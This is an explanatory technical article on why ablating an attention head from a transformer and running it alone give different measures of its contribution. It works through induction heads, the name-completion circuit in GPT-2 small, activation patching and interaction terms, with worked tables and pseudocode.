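# Removing and extracting attention heads: why two ways of measuring a head's contribution can disagree

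## What a head writes, and two ways to test what it contributes

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, often want to know how much one head contributes to a behaviour, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. They can delete the head's output from the intact model and measure how much the behaviour weakens, or they can switch off all the heads, restore only that one, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. The two measurements often disagree, and explaining why requires knowing exactly what a head outputs and what other heads do with it.

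### The residual stream and the write

A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while the layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work within a single position. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. A late component can therefore read what a much earlier one added, and can cancel that addition only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and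 multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Each head in an attention layer does two separable things. The first is to settle where it looks. The head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at every position so far. The dot products of the query with the keys, once a softmax has made them positive and scaled them to sum to one, are the attention weights. The second is to settle what it copies. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

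write at position i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The result is a vector as wide as the residual stream, which the head adds to the stream. This vector is usually called the head's write. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses the word for the vector "after its output projection".

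The standard formula for an attention layer obscures the heads' separate writes, because it stacks the averaged values of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same result as a sum of separate writes. One head's write can therefore be deleted without changing the rest of the sum. This works even when several heads share the same keys and values, as they do in many recent models. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), for example, zeroes a single head's output matrix, which removes only that head's term. The deletion has to happen before the summing, because no slice of the layer's output belongs to one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) documents this pitfall.

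### How one head uses another head's write

Heads in the same layer all read the stream as it was before that layer, so they cannot affect one another. A head in a later layer can depend on an earlier one, because it computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the earlier head's write. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds. In query composition (Q-composition), the earlier write changes the later head's queries. In key composition (K-composition), it changes the keys those queries are matched against. Both alter the attention weights. Value composition (V-composition) changes what the later head copies but not the weights, so the two heads behave like one longer-range head. A later head does not have to depend on an earlier one, since a head typically works with vectors between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the stream, and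 two heads can easily use directions that do not overlap.

The best-known composed pair is the one behind induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text. Take a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where a plausible next word is "sat" again. Two heads produce it:

1. An early head, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the position just before it and writes which token stood there. At "sat", the stream now carries the information that the preceding token was "cat".
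2. A later head, the induction head, forms a query at the final "cat" that matches positions preceded by "cat". The key at "sat" fits, because the head computes that key from a stream containing the first head's write. The induction head attends to "sat", copies it, and raises its logit.

This is K-composition, and the second head cannot work without it. An attention score depends only on the stream at the two positions it compares. The score for "sat" therefore cannot depend on the word before "sat" unless an earlier head has written that word into the stream at "sat", as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. This is why ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each key was blended with the key at the preceding position, which supplies what the previous-token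 head would have written. One-layer models with this change learned to predict late tokens much better than early ones, an ability that ordinary one-layer models barely develop.

The mechanism also appears outside toy models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt". They found that one set of heads copies information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and another attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict that name.

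All three kinds of composition can occur in a single task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traces the answer, "Mary", to a circuit (a subset of components responsible for a behaviour) of 26 heads. At the end of the sentence, heads called name movers copy a name to the output. A second group of heads changes the name movers' queries, which steers their attention away from the repeated name, John. The second group receives John's position through its values from heads active at the second "John". Some of those are induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads through their keys. Deleting a head early in this chain removes its own output and also changes the outputs of later heads that depend on it.

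### The metric

Measuring a head's contribution requires a number for the behaviour. This is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. For the sentence above, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for the intact model over 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is also the log of the odds between the two tokens, so 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". These odds compare only the two names. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to every other word in the vocabulary.

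The logit difference suits this kind of work because it is nearly linear in the writes. Each of the two answer tokens has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of a head's write with the difference between these vectors is, up to the final rescaling, what the write directly adds to the logit difference. Li and colleagues rank heads by this score, but they do not assume that the scores will sum to the effect of switching the heads off. Although writes always add up in the residual stream, their effects on the logit difference may not, because the final rescaling is nonlinear and later components respond to a missing write.

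Researchers also use other metrics (probability, accuracy, the loss on the next token), and the choice of metric can reverse a result. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Deleting most of the heads that were *not* induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, although the models had not become any better at predicting text. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both by ordinary means and from the context, so damaging the ordinary means leaves more for the context to contribute.

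### The two estimates

Let N be the set of all heads under study. For any subset S of N, F(S) is the value of the metric when the heads in S write normally, the writes of all other heads in N are set to zero, and the embeddings and MLPs keep running. F(N) is the score of the intact model, and F(no heads) is the score with every head in N off. Zero is the simplest reference value for a switched-off write, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and instead used the head's average write on similar sentences with unrelated names.

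For a head, or a set of heads, A:

- The **remove estimate** is what the model loses when one deletes A from the intact model: R(A) = F(N) − F(N without A).
- The **extract estimate** is what the model gains when A writes and no other head does: E(A) = F(A) − F(no heads).
- The **gap** is the first minus the second: D(A) = R(A) − E(A).

E(A) is the gain from switching A on first, and R(A) is the gain from switching it on last. Either can be negative. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes heads that write against the correct name, so switching one of them on lowers the logit difference.

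Suppose a model has only two heads, a and b, and the four possible runs give these scores:

| Heads that write | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| a only | 3 |
| b only | 4 |
| a and b | 6 |

Removing a from the intact model lowers F by 6 − 4 = 2. Extracting it raises F by 3 − 1 = 2. For b the figures are 6 − 3 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3. The gap is zero for both heads because a adds 2 whether or not b is there, and b adds 3 whether or not a is there. For any number of heads, if F(S) is F(no heads) plus a fixed amount for each head in S, then R(A) and E(A) both equal the sum of the fixed amounts for the heads in A.

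A model with one attention layer, no MLPs and no rescaling behaves in exactly this way. Elhage and colleagues show that its logits are a sum of one term from the embedding and one from each head, and with a single layer there are no later heads for a missing write to affect. This isn't guaranteed in real models, because their heads read one another's writes and sometimes duplicate one another's work. The measurements also depend on whether the remaining heads recompute their writes during the intervention or reuse stored ones.

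R and E measure different things, so when they disagree, neither should be used to correct the other. R is the right measure of what the working model would lose without a head, because every other head stays in place and can still depend on the missing write or compensate for it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), for example, examines how far benchmark scores fall when certain heads of a reasoning model stop writing. Testing a claim that a few heads carry out a task between them requires E, which excludes any help from the other heads. An induction head extracted on its own has no previous-token head to read from, so a low E is weak evidence about how much it contributes to the intact model.

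### The same tests under other names

Papers rarely speak of removing and extracting. Their terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Common names | Which heads write | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| knockout or ablation of A; test of necessity | all except A | R(A) |
| keep-only test; circuit-only run; test of sufficiency | only A | F(A), or E(A) after subtracting F(no heads) |
| faithfulness of a circuit A | only A, compared with all | F(N) − F(A) |

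*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), a study of how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms, matches these two tests most closely. It counts a circuit as necessary if performance drops when the circuit's heads are ablated and everything else is kept, and as sufficient if the model still performs the task when only those heads are kept and all the others are ablated.

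"Knockout" and "ablation" strictly mean switching something off. Researchers do this in both tests, but the tests differ in which heads are off. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Michel and colleagues switched off the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time in 2019. Wang and colleagues also use knockouts to define the circuit-only run, in which they knock out everything outside the circuit.

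*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines faithfulness as a comparison of the full model with the circuit alone. This looks like an extraction, but it is also a removal, because the score F(N) − F(A) is by definition the remove estimate for all the heads outside A. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit scores 3.10, which is 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56. That difference measures the effect of removing every head outside the circuit. An extract estimate for the circuit would also require the score with every head off. If that score were 3, the circuit would be contributing only 0.10.

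Papers use "necessity" in a fairly consistent sense but measure it on different scales. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage done by removing a random set of matching size and make-up, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports the share of the model's original margin that disappears, so a value above 1 means the decision has flipped.

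Some tests of "sufficiency" are not extractions. *Characterize Then Distill* copies the heads' outputs from one patient's note into the run on another patient's note. Li and colleagues replace the writes of selected heads with their averages from prompts of the opposite type, while the rest of the model keeps running. In one of their settings, a single head of Pythia-410M, a small open model, scored 0.91 out of 1 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. Despite these high scores, they state that recovery of this kind does not prove the head could do the job alone, since all the other heads were still writing. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* the patching tests for necessity and sufficiency act only at the last token, whereas the ablations act at every token, so even within one paper the numbers may not describe the same intervention. A published sufficiency score can be read as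 E(A) only if the other heads were off and the score with no heads has been subtracted.

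## Running the two interventions

Both estimates come from one operation: run the model while only a chosen set of heads writes, then read off the metric.

### Step by step

To compute the remove estimate for a set of heads A:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and record the metric, F(N).
2. Choose the heads in A, the token positions at which to edit them, and the reference value that will replace their writes.
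3. Run the same prompt again, replacing the writes of A and leaving everything else running. The metric is now F(N without A).
4. Subtract this score from F(N).

To compute the extract estimate for the same heads:

1. Run the prompt with every head in N at the reference value and record F(no heads).
2. Run it again with the heads in A writing and all the others still at the reference value. The metric is now F(A).
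3. Subtract F(no heads) from F(A).

Then repeat both over many prompts and average. In pseudocode, with zero as the reference value and the edit at every position:

```
def F(S, stored=None):
    x = embed(prompt)
    for layer in model:
        z = {}
        for h in layer.heads:
            if h not in S:  z[h] = 0             # switched off
            elif stored:    z[h] = stored[h]     # saved in the intact run
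            else:           z[h] = h.attend(x)   # computed from the current stream
        x = x + sum(W_O[h] @ z[h] for h in layer.heads)
        x = x + layer.mlp(x)
    return metric(unembed(x))

remove  = F(N) - F(N - A)
extract = F(A) - F(empty_set)
```

The code leaves out rescaling and bias terms. Its `stored` argument matters a great deal for extraction, as explained below.

When the reference value is zero, the baseline F(no heads) depends only on the last token and its position in the text, because only attention moves information between positions. For a sentence that ends "John gave a drink to", it measures whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John" given only "to" and its position. This preference averages out to zero if each name is the right answer equally often across otherwise matched prompts. If "Mary" is always right, the preference stays in the score and is wrongly attributed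 to the heads unless it is subtracted. A mean reference value gives a different baseline because it leaves the constant part of each head's output in place, as *Thinking Sparks!* points out.

An intervention that edits only some positions can miss a head's contribution entirely. Li and colleagues edit writes only at the final token, which suits a head that copies an answer to the end of the prompt. But in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head makes its useful write at "sat", so an edit at the last token would miss it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ablates heads at every position because a later layer may read a write in the middle of the text and carry its effect to the end. An extraction should likewise turn off the other heads at every position, because heads that are off only at the last token can still move information among the earlier ones.

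Testing every head of GPT-2 small separately takes 144 runs for each estimate, plus the two baselines shared by all the heads. This takes little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the parameter count raised to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes more compute. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models.

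Gradients offer a shortcut. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) approximates the rise in loss from deleting a head as

change in loss ≈ −g · h + ½ Σₖ ηₖ hₖ²

where h is the head's output, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and ηₖ is the curvature along coordinate k. *Characterize Then Distill* uses only the gradient term to screen 1,600 heads with one backward pass, then runs exact ablations on the highest-ranked ones. The screen agrees only moderately with the exact effects, so the paper judges every set of heads by exact intervention. A gradient taken in the intact model also approximates removal only. A comparable shortcut for extraction would need the gradient from the run with no heads.

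### Where to place the edit

The edit has to come before the output matrix mixes the heads. In GPT-2 small, that matrix receives 768 numbers at every position, 64 from each of the layer's 12 heads, so zeroing a head's 64 numbers removes that head's contribution to the layer's output. The matrix also returns 768 numbers, but each is a mixture of all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them removes only part of every head's contribution.

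Juli Huang found this second edit in an existing implementation and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. The mistake is easy to make because programming libraries let users intercept the output of the whole attention module, and a slice of that output can be the same size as one head's output. The correct edit intercepts the input to the output projection.

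Huang compared the two interventions on a copying task. Each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang deleted each of the 144 heads in turn, once with each intervention, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The effects measured by the two interventions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no head in common.

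The mistake isn't visible in the scores, because the wrong edit also changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's code therefore tests the edit before the experiment starts. It checks that the edit zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that undoing the edit restores the original output exactly. These checks are worth copying for extraction, where the same mistake would keep a twelfth of the coordinates of every head's write in the layer and discard the rest.

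Two smaller details can also affect the results. A head's width is not always the stream's width divided by the number of heads, so the code should read it from the model's configuration, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* does. GPT-2's output projection also adds a bias vector that belongs to no head. Zeroing the projection's input leaves this bias in the stream, while zeroing the layer's whole output removes it. If F(no heads) is computed one way and F(A) the other, the extract estimate will include the effect of the bias.

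### Controls

Even when the edit is correctly placed, ranking the heads always produces a top five, whether or not those heads do anything special. To guard against this, Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring anything, then used one half only to select the five heads and the other only to test them. The rankings of all 144 heads were nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

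Huang then compared the selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads, and with 1,000 draws that took the same number of heads from the same layers but excluded the selected ones. Huang also used addition problems as a second task, to test whether the heads matter specifically for copying. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so accuracy could not fall, and Huang measured log-probability instead. The table gives the average fall per head, in nats (units of natural log-probability).

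| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |

No random draw of either kind matched the selected heads on copying, in either model (p = 0.001). The evidence that the selected heads matter more for copying than for addition is weaker. In GPT-2 small, 7.8% of random draws did at least as well on that comparison, and when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was clear (p = 0.001).

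The 0.412 is an average over five separate deletions, so it is not the remove estimate for the five heads as a set. Three of the five are in the first layer, where no head can be an induction head. Huang does not claim that the five heads do the copying.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removes heads as a set. Deleting four selected heads from the first layer of a trained model cut accuracy on the test task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while deleting four other heads from that layer left it at 84.7%. The loss on ordinary text rose by similar amounts, from 1.706 to 1.823 without the selected heads and to 1.802 without the others, so the selected heads were not just more important in general. Deleting all 16 heads in the layer cut accuracy to 12.9%.

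These runs also serve as an extraction of the other twelve first-layer heads, since those are the only heads in that layer that write when the four selected heads are off. If N is the set of first-layer heads, the extract estimate for those twelve is 15.1 − 12.9 = 2.2 percentage points. Someone planning both tests can therefore use the same run for each. Extraction can also use random controls, which involve keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers and measuring how much of the behaviour they restore.

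### Recomputed and stored writes

During an extraction, the heads in A read a stream that contains only the embeddings, the outputs the MLPs compute from them, and the writes of any earlier heads in A, so nearly all of their normal input is missing. One can either compute their writes from this reduced stream (recomputed writes) or insert writes saved from the intact run (stored writes).

With recomputed writes, the extract estimate measures what the heads can do without help from other heads, whereas with stored writes it measures how much their normal output contributes when no other head adds to it. That output already reflects any help the heads received from earlier heads in the intact run, so a high score with stored writes does not mean that they could have produced the output by themselves.

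Removing heads involves the same choice for the remaining heads. If they recompute their writes, the missing input changes what later heads write. Some lose information they use, and others may compensate for the loss. If the remaining heads keep their stored writes, the removal can affect the output only directly or through MLPs.

The two choices together give four estimators. The last three columns show the routes by which the writes of A can affect the metric.

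| Estimate | Heads in A | Other heads | To the logits | Through MLPs | Through later heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, recomputed | off | recompute | yes | yes | yes |
| Remove, stored | off | stored | yes | yes | no |
| Extract, recomputed | recompute | off | yes | yes | only heads in A |
| Extract, stored | stored | off | yes | yes | no |

The stored versions need no new baselines, because F(N) and F(no heads) do not change. Inserting every stored write reproduces the intact run, and when every head is off, there is nothing to insert.

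An invented example with the induction pair shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose a model has only a previous-token head and an induction head, with no MLPs and no final rescaling. The logit difference is 0 with both heads off and 4 with both on. The previous-token head alone scores 0, because its write has no direct effect on the answer. The induction head alone scores 0.5, because without the other head's write it cannot find the right position, and it copies a little of everything. The estimates are then:

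| | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, recomputed | 3.5 | 4 |
| Remove, stored | 0 | 4 |
| Extract, recomputed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Extract, stored | 0 | 4 |

The previous-token head affects the output only through the induction head, so its effect disappears once the induction head's write is fixed. Extracting the induction head alone gives 4 if we restore its stored write, and 0.5 if we recompute the write without the previous-token head. Extracting both heads together with recomputed writes gives 4, because the induction head then receives the previous-token head's output. If a paper reports "the effect of the induction head" without naming the estimator, the figure could be either 4 or 0.5.

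In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran a removal with stored writes on a trained model. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples in the prompt. The trained model was 99.99% accurate. They then deleted every write from the first layer, while giving the second layer its attention patterns and values from the intact run. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points.

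The model still needs the first layer, because the induction heads in the second layer rely on previous-token heads in the first. Inserting the saved patterns and values preserved that contribution. Singh and colleagues ran the test to find out whether the first layer also contributes directly to the output, and by the end of training it hardly does.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Between recomputing everything and storing everything lies a version that Olsson and colleagues call pattern-preserving ablation. It takes two runs:

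1. Run the intact model and save the attention weights of every head. Discard the output.
2. Run the model again with the write of the chosen head at zero. Force every head to use its saved attention weights, but let it compute its values from the current stream.

With frozen attention patterns, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but what they copy can change. The deletion still acts through their values, but no longer through their queries or keys. In the invented example, removing the previous-token head would then not lower the score, because the induction head would still attend to the right word and copy it. Patterns can also be frozen for extraction. The induction head, run alone with its saved attention weights, would score 4 provided that the values it copies come from the token embeddings.

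Freezing the patterns also simplifies the mathematics, because with constant attention weights a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. In a model without MLPs, deleting a head then subtracts from the logits every term that passes through that head, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. Olsson and colleagues note that this does not hold for models with MLPs, because MLPs are not linear.

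The main ablation results in their paper all use frozen attention patterns, so they exclude what a head contributes by changing where later heads attend. The effect of this exclusion varies. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) measured how deleting heads changed a model's ability to predict human reading times, and found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results.

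A researcher can freeze only some of the heads. Singh and colleagues' pseudocode takes one list of heads to delete and another of heads whose attention patterns should be preserved, so a researcher can fix the pattern of one later head and let the others change.

### What "the rest" covers

Extracting a head means switching off all the other heads, either in the whole model or only in that head's layer. Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight heads in the second layer and left the first layer running. With only the strongest head left on in the second layer, accuracy was 98%. That head could still use the previous-token heads in the first layer. If the first layer had been off too, it would have had no way to match the image to an example. The 98% is F(A), and the extract estimate would be that figure minus the accuracy with the whole second layer off.

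Heads outside the scope N run normally in all four scores, F(N), F(N without A), F(A) and F(no heads), so a smaller N leaves more heads running to support the extracted ones. Any report of a result should therefore include N.

All four estimators in the table let the MLPs recompute, so a head can have an effect through them without doing anything meaningful. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a head whose output happens to keep the inputs of some MLP neurons in their usual range. Deleting the head shifts those inputs and disrupts the neurons, even though the head carried no relevant information.

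For removal, one can block the head's indirect effect through the MLPs by storing the MLP outputs along with the writes of the other heads. This leaves only the direct effect, including its effect on the final rescaling. Extraction cannot use the same fix, because MLP outputs from the intact run already contain information from the switched-off heads. Instead, one can switch the MLPs off as well, in both F(A) and F(no heads). This isolates the heads more completely, but it also removes anything the MLPs would have computed from the tokens alone, which the heads may need, so a low score may be weak evidence about the heads.

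### Activation patching

Activation patching is the test most easily confused with extraction. It uses two prompts: a clean one, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces the writes of A with those saved from the clean prompt, and measures how far the clean answer returns:

patching effect = (score on the corrupted prompt with clean writes for A) − (score on the corrupted prompt)

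*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses two prompts that both contain a record listing a website and its IP address. The clean prompt asks for the address, and the corrupted one asks what category the record belongs to. The test inserts a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the address becomes more probable, even though the corrupted prompt doesn't ask for it. The reverse test, which inserts the corrupted output into the clean run, is a remove estimate whose reference value comes from another prompt.

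Patching adds the writes of A to a run that lacked them, while the other heads still process the corrupted prompt. Later heads can respond to the inserted write. In the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues, for example, patching the heads that steer the name movers should restore the right answer, because the name movers are still on and can act on the change. Extracting the steering heads should do little to restore it, because the name movers are off. This is why Li and colleagues do not treat recovery under patching as proof of a sufficient subnetwork.

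*Characterize Then Distill* also uses a different scale, dividing the recovery from patching a set of heads by the recovery from patching all 1,600. A score of 1 means that patching the set restored as much of the original decision as patching every head, and a score of 0 means that it restored none. The zero point is the corrupted run, in which every head still produces output, not a run with no heads.

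The two tests agree if both prompts have the same length and end in the same token, and if every head outside A keeps its write from the corrupted prompt, so that no later head can respond to the patch. After patching, the stream at the last position then contains the embedding shared by both prompts, the clean writes of A and the corrupted writes of everything else. Extraction with stored writes produces the same stream if the reference value is the corrupted write instead of zero, so the patching effect equals the extract estimate.

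## What the difference between the two estimates measures

When every head that is on recomputes its write, subtracting the extract estimate from the remove estimate leaves four scores:

D(A) = [F(N) − F(N without A)] − [F(A) − F(no heads)]
= F(N) − F(N without A) − F(A) + F(no heads)

### The gap as an interaction

Let B be all the heads in N outside A. Starting from no heads, switching on A alone raises the score by F(A) − F(no heads), and switching on B alone raises it by F(B) − F(no heads). Switching on both raises it by F(N) − F(no heads). If neither group affected what the other contributes, the joint rise would equal the sum of the two separate rises. It exceeds that sum by

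[F(N) − F(no heads)] − [F(A) − F(no heads)] − [F(B) − F(no heads)] = F(N) − F(A) − F(B) + F(no heads)

Since B is N without A, this is D(A). The gap is therefore the interaction between A and all the other heads on the chosen metric. A positive gap means the two groups contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative gap means they contribute less.

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so a set of heads and its complement always have the same gap, even when the two sets have different removal and extraction estimates. In the invented induction example, the previous-token head gets 3.5 from removal and 0 from extraction, and the induction head gets 4 and 0.5, so both gaps are 3.5. The gap alone therefore cannot show that the induction head depends on the previous-token head rather than the reverse.

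The same algebra gives R(A) + E(B) = F(N) − F(no heads), so one can work out the extract estimate for one side from a removal on the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report removals on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small that allow this calculation. They used 1,000 prompts and replaced switched-off writes with those from a paired prompt in which no name repeats. Switching off the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and switching off the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Switching off all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The extract estimates and gaps in this table follow by subtraction:

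| | Circuit (26 heads) | All other heads (118) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove estimate | 4.75 | 1.44 |
| Extract estimate | 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 | 3.68 − 4.75 = −1.07 |
| Gap | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is on and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is off. This is why switching off all the heads does less damage than switching off the circuit alone, as it did on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the interaction as −2.52. The sign is reversed because they add up the damage from removals, and the last digit differs because of rounding.

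### One term for every group of heads

The gap combines every interaction between A and the rest into one number. To see which interactions it includes, one can split F into one term for each group of heads. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who used them to study what a coalition of players earns. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) applies them to the inputs of a neural network and explains each one as the extra benefit that a group brings beyond what its members bring alone or in smaller groups. The definition works equally well for heads:

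- For one head, I(a) = F(a) − F(no heads).
- For two heads, I(ab) = F(ab) − F(no heads) − I(a) − I(b).
- For three heads, I(abc) is F(abc) − F(no heads) minus the three single terms and the three pair terms.

Larger groups follow the same pattern. In general, with S running over all subsets of T, including the empty one and T itself,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F(S)

The score F(S) equals F(no heads) plus the terms of all the non-empty groups inside S. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) interprets each term as a logical AND, because a group's term enters the score only if every member of the group is present. I(abc) also equals the interaction between a and b when c is on, minus their interaction when c is off, a recursive property that *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) lists among the terms' axioms.

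Both estimates are sums of these terms:

| Quantity | Groups whose terms it adds up |
|---|---|
| E(A) | groups that lie wholly inside A |
| R(A) | groups with at least one member in A |
| D(A) | groups with at least one member in A and at least one outside |

Extraction leaves only the heads in A on, so its estimate includes only the terms of groups entirely inside A. Removal turns off the heads in A, so its estimate includes the term of every group with at least one head in A. Subtracting the extraction estimate from the removal estimate leaves the terms of groups with heads both inside and outside A.

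The gap of A therefore never includes an interaction between two heads within A. Suppose the induction pair sits in a larger model whose other heads do nothing for this task. Each head on its own has a gap of 3.5. The pair as a set has R = E = 4 and a gap of 0, although neither head achieves much without the other. A zero gap for a circuit suggests that the circuit doesn't interact with the rest of the model on balance, but it doesn't show whether the contributions of the heads inside it are additive. If A contains every head in N, the gap is zero by definition.

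Computing every term would take one run for each subset of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³ runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Computing the gap takes four runs and gives the sum of all the crossing terms, but not the individual terms. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a more general result. They measure how much deleting a head changes the output, first in the intact model and then after deleting a set of other heads. The change from the first measurement to the second equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link the head to that set. If the set contains all the other heads, the second measurement is the head's extract estimate, and the change is the gap with its sign reversed.

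Gong and colleagues start their expansion from the intact model and count the heads they remove, whereas Harsanyi dividends start from no heads and count those that are switched on, so the individual terms differ. In a model with three heads, Gong and colleagues' pair term for a and b equals −[I(ab) + I(abc)], because c is on throughout. A published "pairwise interaction" can therefore depend on whether the remaining heads were on or off, and comparing two such figures requires knowing this for both.

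### Heads that add, need each other or duplicate each other

With only two heads, I(ab) is the only crossing term, so the gap equals I(ab). The following three invented models all score 0 with no heads and 4 with both.

| | Add | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(no heads) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F(a) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| F(b) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| F(ab) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove estimate for a | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Extract estimate for a | 2 | 0 | 4 |
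| Gap | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the AND model, the effect requires both heads, so removing either one eliminates it and extracting either one restores none of it. In the OR model, either head alone produces the whole effect, so removing just one changes nothing. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither head matters in the OR model, and one who only extracted them one at a time would make the same mistake about the AND model.

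Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same asymmetry between activation patching, which they call denoising, and the reverse test, noising, which inserts corrupted activations into the clean run. If a third component C computes "A AND B", noising either A or B has an effect, but denoising only one of them has none. If C computes "A OR B", the results are reversed. They associate AND with serial dependence, as when a later head uses what an earlier one wrote, and OR with parallel components such as backup heads.

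Although denoising leaves the other heads on, unlike extraction, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that for a single component, the noising effect minus the denoising effect has the same four-term form as the gap:

(clean run) − (clean run with the corrupted write) − (corrupted run with the clean write) + (corrupted run)

The difference between the two estimates measures the interaction between the component's write and the rest of the stream at that depth, which bypasses the component. This interaction equals δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the component's write between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the rest of the stream, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. It is zero if the later computation is affine, which means linear apart from a constant, and it tends to be small if the two prompts barely differ.

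Their measurements fit this. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads (rank correlation 0.996). On name completion with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The interaction was almost absent from transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles ordinary programs into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own directions of the stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, it was below 0.00001 for every component and input they tried. Testing a circuit-finding method only on compiled models may therefore reveal little about how well it handles interactions in trained ones.

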